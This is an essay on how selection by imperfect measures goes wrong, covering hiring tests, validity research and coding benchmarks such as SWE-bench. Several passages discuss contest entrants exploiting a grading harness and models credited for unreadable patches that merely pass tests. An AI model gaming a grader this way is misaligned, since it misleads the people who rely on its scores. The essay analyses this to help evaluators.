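If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, the goal keeps improving as selection gets stricter. The correlation between measure and goal within the selected group falls toward zero, but very slowly. Statisticians call this weakening range restriction. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign and shows that it stays benign even when the normally distributed goal and discrepancy are related, provided that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. In the example without preparation, the correlation is 0.71 among all applicants, 0.38 among the top 10% and 0.30 among the top 1%, while average ability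 rises from 1.24 in the top 10% to 1.88 in the top 1%. A low correlation among people who have already passed a test therefore does not prove that the test selected poorly.

The result changes if the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows a power law, under which huge values are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that as the pass mark rises, the average goal among those who pass rises at first but then falls, eventually to the average for the whole pool. Along the way, the correlation among the top scorers can become negative, meaning that higher scores in this group go with lower ability.

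This happens because, when errors follow a power law, those above a high threshold exceed it by an average amount proportional to the threshold. Suppose the probability density falls as the error to the power 3.5 and the pass mark is 10. Candidates with an ability of 1 need an error of at least 9 to pass, and those who pass exceed the mark by 6 on average. Candidates with an ability of 0 need an error of at least 10, and those who pass exceed the mark by 6.7 on average. The less able candidates pass a little less often, but those who pass score higher on average. With a bell curve, the average excess shrinks as the required error grows, so among those who pass, the more able candidates still score higher on average.

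A harness that entrants can exploit may create errors with this kind of tail. For example, a coding contest might have 1,000 entrants, 990 of them honest, with scores made up of ability and luck as before. The best honest score would usually be around 4.6. The other ten entrants, whose ability is average, each exploit the harness to get a score of 5.5. Across all entrants, the correlation between score and ability falls only from 0.71 to 0.66. An auditor who examined 100 entrants at random would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no exploits, even though the top ten scores would almost certainly all be exploits.

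The table shows the average ability of the people selected, in standard deviations above the average entrant. The figures are for a very large pool with the same proportions.

| Entrants selected | If all are honest | If ten exploit the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| Top 50 | 1.46 | 1.22 |
| Top 20 | 1.71 | 0.94 |
| Top 10 | 1.88 | 0.00 |

The exploits barely affect an employer who interviews the top 100 scorers, and interviewing only the top 50 still yields abler candidates. Narrowing the group further makes the candidates worse, and the ten highest scorers are no abler than ten people drawn at random. In a pool of this size, ten identical exploits have the same effect as a power law, though they don't follow one.

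El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give rules of thumb. They suggest that if measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than about the top 49% may be counterproductive, and that safely choosing the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures should not be applied directly to hiring, because they assume a power-law discrepancy and a goal with an upper limit, and come from formulas meant for measures that are already almost perfect. When the goal also follows a power law, the problem begins only at much stricter cutoffs. In one of their calculations, it begins at about the top one in four million, although the rule of thumb would put it at about one in 256. If the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, the highest scores become the most trustworthy. This would happen if a few engineers were vastly better than everyone else while the test's errors stayed modest.

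The average ability of those selected can fall below that of the whole pool only if the discrepancy depends on the goal. This seems quite possible with tests, since someone who can't get a good score honestly has more reason to look for an exploit. If the ten exploiters in the example were on average one standard deviation below the pool in ability, the top ten would be too. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest discrepancies go with the lowest values of the goal, and selecting on the measure drives the goal to its minimum. In their example, this happens faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. This is only one example, but it shows that predicting the damage requires knowing who makes the errors as well as how the errors are distributed.

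One possible defense is to select less aggressively. *Embedded Agency* describes quantilization, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted pool instead of taking the highest scorer. If scores overstate quality by an average of c across the pool, then a random pick from the top fraction f overstates it by at most c/f on average, since at worst all of the overstatement is in that fraction. In the contest, the exploits add an average of 0.055 points per entrant, so the average overstatement is at most 0.55 points for a random pick from the top 100 and 5.5 points for one from the top ten. However, the employer can no longer reliably get the best honest entrant. It would probably do better to examine the leading entries and throw out the exploits, if someone can recognize them.

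### Where the effort goes

The discussion so far has treated ability as fixed, but a test also influences what candidates practice and what developers train for. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure performance on only some of them. The worker has limited effort to divide among the tasks, so a larger bonus for a measured task draws effort away from the others.

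Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of part of the job and the worker responds strongly to incentives. The harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the case for rewarding the one that is easy to measure. Their leading example is the debate over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favor of the basic skills on the exam. Both can be right, because teachers may work harder overall but divide their effort less well among these goals.

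A software engineer with 100 free hours before a round of interviews faces a similar choice between reading the code of a large project and practicing timed puzzles. If only the puzzles count, the best plan for getting hired is to spend all 100 hours on them, even if every employer would prefer someone who had read the code. An AI developer with a limited training budget has the same incentive when a benchmark like SWE-bench gives full credit for an unreadable patch that passes the tests. Unlike noise, which only hides ability that people have, misdirected effort leaves them with less of the ability that the employer wanted.

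*Subjective versus Objective Incentives Teacher Productivity* (2022) reports a randomized trial in 230 Pakistani schools whose results fit the theory. Some teachers had incentives based on test scores, and others had incentives based on their managers' evaluations. Both schemes raised test scores by similar amounts, but pupils did worse on other outcomes under the test-based scheme than under the evaluation-based one. Teaching quality also fell under the test-based scheme, while the managers' evaluations increased teachers' attendance.

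Teachers under contract are in a different position from job applicants, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the trial suggests that an informed person's judgment can protect the parts of a job that a score leaves out. An engineer who reads a candidate's code, not just its cycle count, plays much the same role as the managers did.

### Scores that mix ability with skill at gaming

People also differ in how good they are at raising a score. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models each person as having a natural action, the score they would get if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can raise that score. An observer sees only the final score. As the stakes increase, people with high gaming ability raise their scores the most, so the observer learns more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

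A score can become less informative even if the test doesn't change. Frankel and Kartik point out that showing a score to more observers can make it less informative for those who already relied on it, because people have more reason to work on raising a score that is widely seen. A puzzle that one small company uses may work well until ten larger companies adopt it. Similarly, a benchmark that a few researchers consult may become less informative once its results appear in product announcements.

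A later paper by the same economists, Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, considers what the person using the score should do. The score is

x = η + mβγ,

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, m is how easy the score is to manipulate, and β is how strongly the decision depends on the score. An employer might, for example, use the score to decide at what level of seniority to hire someone. If β is zero, nobody has a reason to game the test, and the score reveals η perfectly but the employer makes no use of it.

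In the paper's main numerical example, η and γ are unrelated and vary equally, and m is 1. An employer who takes scores at face value sets β to 1, and gaming then lowers the correlation between score and natural action to 0.71. Even after subtracting the average boost, this employer has an average squared error of 1.00, no better than if it had ignored the scores. An employer that keeps re-estimating the relationship and adjusting settles at a β of 0.68, where the correlation is 0.83 and the error is 0.32. The best β is 0.59, because the reduction in gaming raises the correlation to 0.86 and the error falls to 0.29. Most of the benefit in this example comes from allowing for gaming at all, and deliberately underusing the score adds only a little.

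Underusing the score also takes discipline. Even at the best weight, the data would always seem to justify giving the score more, and an employer that did so would bring the gaming back. Frankel and Kartik add that competition makes restraint harder, since a bank or college that gives a score less weight than the data justify puts itself at a disadvantage. Most employers of programmers are probably in that position, because candidates practice for the whole industry's interviews. One company that gave puzzles less weight would lose information and do little to discourage practice. The maker of a widely used benchmark has more influence over how much people gain by gaming it.

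### When preparation is good evidence

The willingness and ability to prepare may be just what an employer wants to find, so preparation is not always the nuisance described above. The classic source for this view is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). As Frankel and Kartik explain, effort to raise a score need not destroy any information if abler people find it easier to raise theirs. Everyone may inflate their scores, but abler people inflate theirs further, and an observer who knows this can still tell who is abler.

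Suppose a job is worth 100 hours of preparation to any candidate. Strong programmers need 40 hours to learn to pass the interview and weak ones need 150. Only the strong ones will prepare, so passing is excellent evidence of ability even if the puzzles have nothing to do with the job. Now suppose someone publishes the questions with model answers that anybody can memorize in ten hours. Both groups prepare and both pass, so the employer can no longer use the result to tell them apart. An interviewer can restore some of the difference in preparation time by asking follow-up questions that someone who only memorized the answer can't handle. This is one of the main arguments for live coding interviews over take-home tests.

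In the earlier example, preparation had a variance of 2 and was unrelated to ability, and it lowered the test's correlation with ability from 0.71 to 0.50. If preparation and ability were instead correlated at about 0.44, the test would be as informative as it was before anyone prepared. If they were correlated at 0.7, preparation would raise the test's correlation with ability to 0.81.

*Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) provides evidence that this can happen. It studies Brazil's national school exam, which was created to measure the quality of high schools. Federal universities replaced their own admission exams with it at different times between 2009 and 2017. Most Brazilian students go to college near home, so in any given year the exam decided access to the best local universities for some students and very little for others. The paper compares how results changed as universities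 in different states adopted the exam, using only students who were likely to have taken it anyway.

When the stakes rose, the correlation between students' scores and their later persistence and graduation in college increased by roughly 10 to 30 percent. The increase also appeared among students in the same college programs, so high scorers' admission to better universities doesn't fully explain it. Preparation seems to have contributed, because scores rose especially at private schools with curricula built around the exam. But these students improved on a broad range of skills, and tended to improve most on those that best predicted college results. The gap in average scores between private and public school students also widened by about 10 percent. The earnings results were inconclusive because the data came too early in the students' careers.

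The Brazilian exam has 180 questions in four subjects and an essay, so preparing for it means learning a good deal of what students need in college. Higher stakes might also have made the scores better evidence of ability by getting some students to try harder. A short programming puzzle covers much less, and practicing for it is more likely to teach tricks that are useful only in interviews. The study is strong evidence that preparation doesn't always make a test less accurate, but weaker evidence that practicing puzzles makes interviews more accurate.

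Whether the signalling argument holds for a hiring test depends mainly on why some people find preparation easier than others. Their preparation is good evidence of how they will do the job if they learn faster or enjoy programming more, but if they have more free time, can pay for coaching or know someone who has seen the questions, it is evidence of those advantages instead. A company whose engineers constantly have to learn new systems also has reason to value the ability to study for a test. Frankel and Kartik note that their advice to give scores less weight can reverse if the person using the score cares enough about the ability to game it.

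The argument is weaker for AI models. A person who studied for three months has shown diligence that will probably continue after they are hired. When a developer trains a model for a benchmark, the effort is the developer's, so the score is no evidence that the model will be diligent for a customer. The training helps the customer only if it improves the model on tasks outside the benchmark, as studying for the Brazilian exam apparently improved students' wider skills. Practice at fixing bugs in one set of projects may well help with others, but someone has to check this on new tasks.

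### What theory cannot supply

These models don't show how large the effect is in any real test. The variance of 2 for preparation was arbitrary. With a variance of 0.5, the average ability of the top 10% of scorers would be 1.11, only slightly below the original 1.24, and with a variance of 8 it would be 0.55. To find the right value, researchers would have to measure how much scores change with practice and how much that change varies from person to person. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain until someone measures how preparation relates to ability.

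Estimating the validity coefficient requires following people after they are hired, and the coefficient may differ between a four-hour optimization problem and a 45-minute puzzle. The tail of the errors is harder to estimate because it depends on rare cases that ordinary samples mostly miss. If an employer inspected 300 randomly chosen entries and found no exploits, it could be reasonably confident only that fewer than about 1% of all entries were exploits. In the contest described above, an exploit rate of 1% was enough to fill all the top ten places.

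## Follow-up studies: do hiring tests predict job performance?

In a predictive-validity study, an employer gives applicants a test, hires some of them, waits until it can judge their work, and then calculates the validity coefficient. Ideally, the employer ignores the scores when hiring, so that low scorers get jobs too, and the supervisors who rate the new employees never see the scores. Few employers are willing to hire people they expect to do badly, so most researchers instead use a concurrent study, which tests current employees and compares their scores with their current ratings. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that about 80% of the studies behind the main published estimates are concurrent.

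*Predictive Validation of a Computer Programmer Selection Test* (Duvall, 1981) followed 32 programmers hired by a tax-processing company between 1977 and 1979. As applicants, they had taken a 55-minute IBM test of letter series, figure series and arithmetic problems. The company considered only applicants who scored at least 51 out of 95. Supervisors rated the programmers' work at least ten months after the test, and the scores did not significantly predict the ratings.

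That result is weak evidence about the test. With 32 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.33 more than half the time. The cutoff also excluded low scorers, which made a correlation even harder to detect.

### How the estimate for work samples fell

Researchers get around small samples by combining many studies in a meta-analysis. The most influential one for hiring, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), summarized 85 years of research on 19 methods. Work-sample tests had the highest validity coefficient, 0.54.

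In *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005) checked whether the studies cited in earlier reviews had really used work sample tests and had sound data. In the studies they kept, the average correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.26, or 0.33 after they corrected for error in the performance measures. Sackett's group used 0.33 when it revised the estimates for all the common hiring methods in 2022.

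| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Middle 80% of settings | How often the higher scorer is the better performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 | 63% |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 | 56% |

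The last column assumes that scores and performance follow bell curves. If an employer picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher work-sample score, it gets the better performer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 68% if the old estimate had been right. The scores account for about 11% of the variation in performance (0.33 squared). The gain is larger when an employer chooses a few people from many applicants, as in the earlier calculation for the top 10% of scorers.

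The fourth column shows how much the coefficient varies from one setting to another. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by a common standard. These interviews have the highest average coefficient, but the middle 80 percent of their coefficients range from 0.18 to 0.66. Coefficients for work-sample tests vary less, and their low end is slightly higher. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer should compare the low ends as well as the averages. They attribute the variation partly to differences in how carefully employers build their tests and what they count as good performance.

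None of these figures is specific to software. The work-sample studies cover many occupations, so applying 0.33 to a take-home coding test assumes that the test predicts job performance about as well as the average work sample. The figure for structured interviews may not apply to coding interviews, since many interviewers choose their own problems and judge the answers by their own standards.

Employers can predict job performance better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues calculate a coefficient of 0.61 for a combination of a structured interview, questions about a candidate's background, and tests of cognitive ability, conscientiousness, integrity and judgment in work situations. Leaving out the cognitive test lowers the coefficient only to 0.56.

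### Range restriction

The absence of low scorers from Duvall's study is an example of range restriction. To see how much this can matter, suppose eight people apply for a job and the employer hires the four with the highest scores, E to H. Suppose we could also learn how well the other four would have performed.

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
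| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Job performance | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Across all eight applicants, the correlation between test score and job performance is 0.76, and the test led the employer to hire the four who would perform best. But among those four the correlation is zero, so an employer who followed up only the hires might conclude that the test was useless.

In larger groups, researchers can estimate what the correlation would have been among all applicants. If an employer hired on the test alone, the usual formula is

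R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)),

where r is the correlation among hires and U is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the hires' scores. Suppose the true correlation is 0.33 and the employer hires the top half. The hires' scores have only 0.60 times the applicants' spread, so U is 1.66, and the correlation among hires is about 0.21. The formula turns this back into 0.33.

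The result depends on using the right U. If researchers found a correlation of 0.33 among employees hired without the test or anything like it, the correct U would be close to 1. Using 1.66 instead would raise the estimate to 0.50.

Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier meta-analyses made this mistake. Researchers can calculate U only if they have applicants' scores, and these usually come from predictive studies, in which the employer may have used the test to hire. The meta-analyses took an average U from those studies and applied it to all the others, most of which were concurrent. In concurrent studies, employers had usually hired people by methods only loosely related to the new test, so the range of scores was much less restricted. When researchers don't know how restricted the scores were, Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction, even though the result may be too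 low.

Critics reply that employers select for ability even when they don't use a test. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, notes that employers ask for degrees and hold interviews, both of which are related to cognitive ability, and that people tend to move into jobs that suit their abilities. The employees in a concurrent study would then be more alike in ability than the applicants were. Kulikowski also objects that the new estimate mixes simple and complex jobs, although cognitive ability matters more in complex ones.

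Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies. But in their simulations the effect was large only when the original hiring method correlated above 0.70 with the new test and the employer had hired a tenth of applicants or fewer. They think few of the studies met both conditions. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) identify the use of national norms, instead of the actual spread of scores among recent local applicants, as another source of overcorrection.

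The argument is mainly about cognitive tests, for which the correction for range restriction accounts for much of the difference between 0.51 and 0.31. Studies from this century average even lower, at 0.23. For work samples, the estimate fell from 0.54 to 0.33 because Roth and colleagues re-examined the underlying studies, so it would not return to 0.54 even if the critics were right. But the 0.33 figure is not corrected for range restriction, so it could be somewhat low.

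### Norvig's remark about programming contests

A well-known claim about Google's hiring shows how drawing conclusions from hires alone can mislead. In a lecture that circulated widely in 2015, Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, described the company's attempts to use machine learning in hiring. *Berkson's paradox* (2015) quotes him as saying that winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job". He suggested that contest winners were used to producing a solution quickly and moving on, while people who took time to make sure things were right did better in the job.

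*No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (Furrow, 2017) describes a model that a Google team built in the mid-2000s to predict employees' performance from facts about them. The model gave a negative weight to taking part in programming contests. It did not record how well people had done, so it treated the winner of a major contest the same as someone who lost in a regional round. Many of the facts were also correlated with one another, which makes the weight on any one of them hard to interpret. Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's own contest, Code Jam, had heard that senior engineers criticized the study and that Google soon dropped it, but describes this as hearsay and possibly exaggerated.

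Norvig later withdrew the claim, explaining that the correlation appeared in a small early data set and disappeared when Google collected more data. If a company checks enough rare characteristics, some will seem related to performance by chance, and people can easily think of a reason afterward.

Even a solid negative correlation among Google's employees would not have shown that contest skill made people worse at the job. An applicant without a strong contest record needs a strong interview to be hired, and vice versa, so the two tend to be negatively related among hires even if they are unrelated among applicants. This effect is called Berkson's paradox. *Berkson's paradox* gives the example of a university that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on contests and on job performance, and admits those whose scores total at least 150. If every combination of scores is equally likely, an eighth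 of applicants get in, and the correlation among them is −0.5.

Real employers can't observe future performance when they hire, but contest results can still correlate negatively with performance among their hires if they give contests too much weight. Suppose that among applicants, later performance has a correlation of 0.3 with contest results and 0.6 with interview results. Contest and interview results are unrelated to each other, and all three measures follow bell curves. If an employer weights contests and interviews equally and hires the top tenth, the correlation between contest results and performance among its hires will be −0.12. If it gives interviews twice the weight, as these figures justify, the correlation will be 0.07.

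So a negative correlation among hires may arise simply because the employer gave contests too much weight. Furrow thinks Google did this in the early 2000s. Furrow, who had a physics degree, a good Code Jam result and no experience, was hired there as an intern after a single phone interview. To explain the effect, Furrow imagines a basketball team that recruits half its players through scouts and half from a list of the country's highest jumpers. The best jumpers on the team would probably be its worst players, even though jumping helps in basketball.

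Other claims about Google's hiring also rely on data about people who passed its interviews. Some may be true, but such data can't show how the rejected applicants would have done. *Interviewing* (2010) quotes Norvig's interview for the book *Coders at Work*, in which he said that one of the best signs of later success was having received the lowest possible score from one interviewer. The book's author, Peter Seibel, pointed out that such a person must have done well on something else to be hired at all. *Google's brainteasers (that don't work) and Johns Hopkins Biostatistics Data Analysis* (Leek, 2013) lists further claims by Google's head of personnel, including that interview scores were unrelated to success and that brainteasers were worthless.

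### What follow-up studies say about software engineers

Employers were using tests to choose programmers by the early 1960s, but few checked whether the tests worked. Duvall cites a 1962 survey in which 137 organizations reported using more than 60 different tests to select programmers and trainees. Only three had carried out validation studies.

The most popular test designed for programmers was IBM's Programmer Aptitude Test. Its scores correlated at 0.36 with managers' ratings of technical performance among 52 programmers, and at 0.31 with ratings of overall performance among 161 programmers at Standard Oil. Both figures are close to current estimates for cognitive tests, which makes sense because the test consisted mostly of number series, figure series and arithmetic questions. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) compares it to a standard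 IQ test and says it had nothing directly to do with programming. These correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether tests in which people write code predict job performance.

The most careful modern attempt to measure coding skill is *Construction and Validation of an Instrument for Measuring Programming Skill* (Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå, 2014). The researchers had 65 professional developers from eight countries solve 19 Java programming tasks over two days. According to Vice's *This automated tool for judging programming ability is kind of ominous*, they built the test on results from 44 developers and checked it on 19 others, which leaves two unaccounted for. Vice also reports that they acknowledged the sample was small.

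They used the Rasch model, which places people's skill and the difficulty of tasks on the same scale. In its simplest form, the probability that a person with skill θ solves a task of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Someone whose skill equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and someone whose skill is one unit higher has a 73% chance. If the model fits, researchers can compare developers who solved different sets of tasks, and a task stands out if strong programmers fail it while weak ones succeed. A count of solved tasks would give the hardest and easiest tasks equal weight.

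The model fitted satisfactorily, and the scores were related to the developers' other characteristics as theory predicted. For example, *Do you really code?* (2021) reports that skill on the test increased with programming experience, most strongly in the first year, but the relationship disappeared after about four years. This matches the finding in other occupations that years of experience barely predict performance, with a coefficient of 0.07. An employer who requires ten years of experience may learn little more than one who requires four.

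These results are good evidence that the test measures something stable that can fairly be called programming skill. But the study did not follow the developers at work, so it gives no validity coefficient for job performance. The researchers suggest using the test in recruitment, though two days of tasks would be a lot to ask of applicants. A company that used only three of the tasks would measure the same skill less precisely.

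Studies linking coding interviews or puzzles to later performance are very hard to find. *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* (Brown and Vaishampayan, 2025) concludes that there is little research on whether take-home tests and other alternatives to the standard interview work, even though candidates may prefer them. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) finds that most of the knowledge tested by 945 public interview-preparation questions has a plausible use in an ordinary software project. But it does not examine whether people who answer the questions well do better at work, and a question about something engineers use can still be a poor way to choose between them.

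Companies that sell tests or interview practice have published some figures. Hicks analyzed data from interviewing.io, a practice-interview company, and found a small correlation of 0.15 between engineers' communication scores and their salaries, but no significant relationship between problem-solving scores and salaries. Hicks warned that a relationship could have gone undetected. Salary also depends on seniority and the local market, as well as performance.

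Criteria Corp's *Technology Company achieves 42% better software engineer performance* describes a follow-up of 96 new engineers who took Criteria's own cognitive and personality tests. This comes closer to the right design, but neither test involves coding. The 42% is also hard to interpret, because a percentage difference in ratings depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rating of 4 is 33% higher than a 3, but if the same scale ran from 0 to 4, those ratings would be 3 and 2, a difference of 50%.

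So most of the evidence for coding tests comes from studies of work samples in other occupations. That evidence reasonably supports using a realistic take-home test, but it is weaker support for a 45-minute puzzle, which resembles the job much less.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test to help managers choose among applicants. Given similar applicants, managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. The managers may have known things the test didn't measure, but on average their exceptions made hiring worse. The jobs were low-skilled service work, not engineering, and the result depends on using a test that has some predictive value, so it doesn't justify trusting an unvalidated coding puzzle over an engineer who has read the candidate's code.

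### The criterion is a proxy too

Hoffman, Kahn and Li judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. That makes sense where turnover is expensive, but a mediocre engineer may stay longer than an excellent one who leaves for a better offer. Length of service is only a proxy for good work, as is every other available criterion.

Most studies use supervisors' ratings to measure job performance. Sackett and colleagues cite estimates that two supervisors' ratings of the same people correlate at about 0.60 in simple jobs and 0.48 in complex ones. If the correlation is 0.48, even a test that measured performance perfectly would correlate at only 0.69 with one supervisor's ratings, because much of each rating reflects that supervisor's own view.

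To correct for disagreement between raters, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the agreement between raters. With agreement of 0.60, the observed correlation of 0.26 for work samples becomes 0.34, close to the published 0.33. With agreement of 0.48, it becomes 0.38. Software engineering is a complex job, so the higher estimate may be more accurate for engineers, if their work samples have the same observed correlation as those for other jobs.

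The correction adjusts for disagreement between supervisors, but not for mistakes they share. If a company's supervisors all favor engineers who release features quickly and don't notice who prevents failures, their ratings will agree well. A timed puzzle might then predict those ratings better than it predicts the engineers' value to the company.

Counting output avoids relying on supervisors' opinions but creates other problems. In research that Sackett and colleagues describe, the number of items supermarket cashiers processed per minute correlated 0.80 on average from one week to another, so four weeks of data gave a very reliable measure. An employer could probably count engineers' pull requests just as reliably. But a pull request that corrects a spelling mistake would count as much as one that fixes a bug that had been losing customers' data, and engineers who knew about the count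 could split their work into smaller pull requests.

A test's apparent value can also depend on what people count as good performance. Cognitive tests have a lower coefficient in recent studies, and Sackett's group reports that this may be because employers now include teamwork and helping colleagues in their ratings. Ratings of programmers have long covered such qualities. Duvall describes a 1963 study in which programmers and supervisors rated the best and worst programmers they had known. The researchers identified six characteristics that mattered, including technical competence, cooperation, clear communication and thoroughness. A coding test can't be expected to predict all of these equally well.

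Psychologists distinguish between maximum performance, which is what people can do, and typical performance, which is what they usually do. Candidates try as hard as they can for a few hours in a test, but employers pay for ordinary work over several years, which also depends on motivation. A follow-up study would probably find a higher correlation between a coding test and a second observed coding exercise than between the test and a year of normal work, but most employers need to know the correlation with normal work.

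### Has anyone validated a coding benchmark this way?

No published study seems to give a validity coefficient for a coding benchmark against outcomes after companies adopted the models. Such a study would record each model's score at release, give all the models similar work in real projects, and measure later outcomes, such as how many of their pull requests maintainers accepted and how many changes were undone within six months. In some experiments, maintainers have reviewed AI code that passed a benchmark's tests, but those reviews can't show how well the code worked afterward.

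This would be easier than following up employees in two respects. A company can give low-scoring models the same tasks as high-scoring ones and discard the results, which avoids the range restriction that makes studies of hires hard to interpret. It can also keep the people who judge a change from knowing which model wrote it.

The small number of models is a bigger difficulty. With ten models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and models from the same developer are too alike to count as independent cases. Developers also replace their models often, so companies may have stopped using a model by the time researchers know how well its code has lasted.

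Including older models would raise the correlation but could make the benchmark look more useful than it is. Suppose benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.33 with usefulness at work among today's leading models. If adding older, weaker models triples the spread of scores, and the same straight-line relationship holds, the formula for range restriction gives a correlation of 0.72. The benchmark would be good for distinguishing this year's models from those of three years ago, but few buyers need help with that, and it would be no better than before for choosing between the current leaders.

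A model can do well on several benchmarks because they all reward practice with the same format, as mentioned earlier. Developers and buyers often find such agreement reassuring, but it makes only luck on one set of tasks an unlikely explanation. Suppose that two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.5 with real engineering ability and 0.8 with familiarity with short, automatically graded tasks, that these two qualities are unrelated, and that the rest of each score is independent noise. The correlation between the benchmarks would be 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.89, which looks like strong confirmation that they measure engineering ability. Yet averaging 100 such benchmarks would raise the correlation with engineering ability only from 0.50 to 0.53, because familiarity would still affect the average after the noise had been removed.

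## Experiments: changing the conditions or the grader

Experiments can show what benchmark scores depend on, which agreement between benchmarks can't. If researchers randomly assign subjects to different conditions and one group scores much lower, the conditions are the likely cause. AI models are convenient subjects because they can attempt the same task twice without remembering the first attempt, whereas a person who has solved a puzzle knows the answer. Researchers can also keep the solutions the same and change the grader, so any difference in scores comes from the grading.

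### A whiteboard with and without an interviewer

In a traditional coding interview, candidates write a solution on a whiteboard and explain their thinking while an interviewer watches. In *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?*, Behroozi, Shirolkar and colleagues (2020) tested how much being watched affects performance by randomly assigning 48 computer science students to two settings. According to FOSSlife's *Whiteboard Coding Stress Reduces Performance by More than Half*, half the students had the usual interview, and the other half worked at a whiteboard alone and discussed their solutions afterward.

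The watched students performed less than half as well as those working in private, and had significantly more stress and mental load. A later paper by Behroozi, Parnin and Brown (2022) puts the improvement from privacy at "nearly two-fold", which would make the drop slightly less than half. With about 24 students in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly ±0.6 standard deviations, so the study is good evidence of a large effect but not of its exact size.

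Both groups in the 2020 experiment used a whiteboard so that the writing surface would not differ between them. *Toward Fixing Bad Practices in Software Engineering Hiring Process* (Behroozi, 2022), a dissertation that reprints the experiment, describes a pilot in which 11 students solved one problem on a whiteboard and another on paper. Their eye movements suggested more mental effort at the whiteboard, but the surface itself might have affected the measurements.

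The watched students had to talk while they worked, and the private group did not, so the drop in their performance could come from the audience, the talking or both. For decades, psychologists have used a similar combination to cause stress on purpose in the Trier social stress test, where people give an interview-style talk and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience. According to Behroozi, neither a demanding task nor an audience reliably causes stress alone, but the two together do. Behroozi, Parnin and Brown later studied interviews in which candidates record their screens and think aloud with nobody present.

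Behroozi and colleagues conclude that interviewers may be rejecting qualified people. This conclusion depends on how much the effect of being watched varies from person to person, which the experiment did not measure. As with preparation, an equal effect on everyone would leave the ranking unchanged, and an employer could lower the pass mark. To measure the variation, researchers would have to test each person in both settings with comparable problems.

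The students were also not applying for a job. The effect could be larger for real applicants because they have more to lose, or smaller because many have practiced for weeks in front of a friend or a coach.

### Benchmark issues rewritten as ordinary requests

How a request is written could also affect the score on a coding benchmark. Bug reports on GitHub often follow a template with several headings, but people who use a coding agent tend to type a sentence or two. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from real sessions with 1,229 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger codebases. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated only the problem, sometimes with an incidental detail such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark issues were that sparse.

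To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues chose 381 benchmark tasks with full descriptions, about half of them bug fixes and half feature requests. They used GPT-5.4 to sort the information in each description by type, drop what ordinary users leave out, and rewrite the rest in a casual tone. The codebase, the gold patch, and the hidden tests stayed the same. Seven models attempted both versions of every task three times.

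| Model | Original issues, % resolved | Ordinary requests, % resolved | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 |

Every model did worse. The average drop was 6.4 points, or about one in seven of the tasks the models had been resolving. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. Kim and colleagues report that the gap between it and Qwen3.7 Plus shifted by a statistically significant 3.7 points, but the averages in the table give a shift of only 1.5. MiMo V2.5 Pro also finished just half a point ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus, less than either model's results typically varied from run to run.

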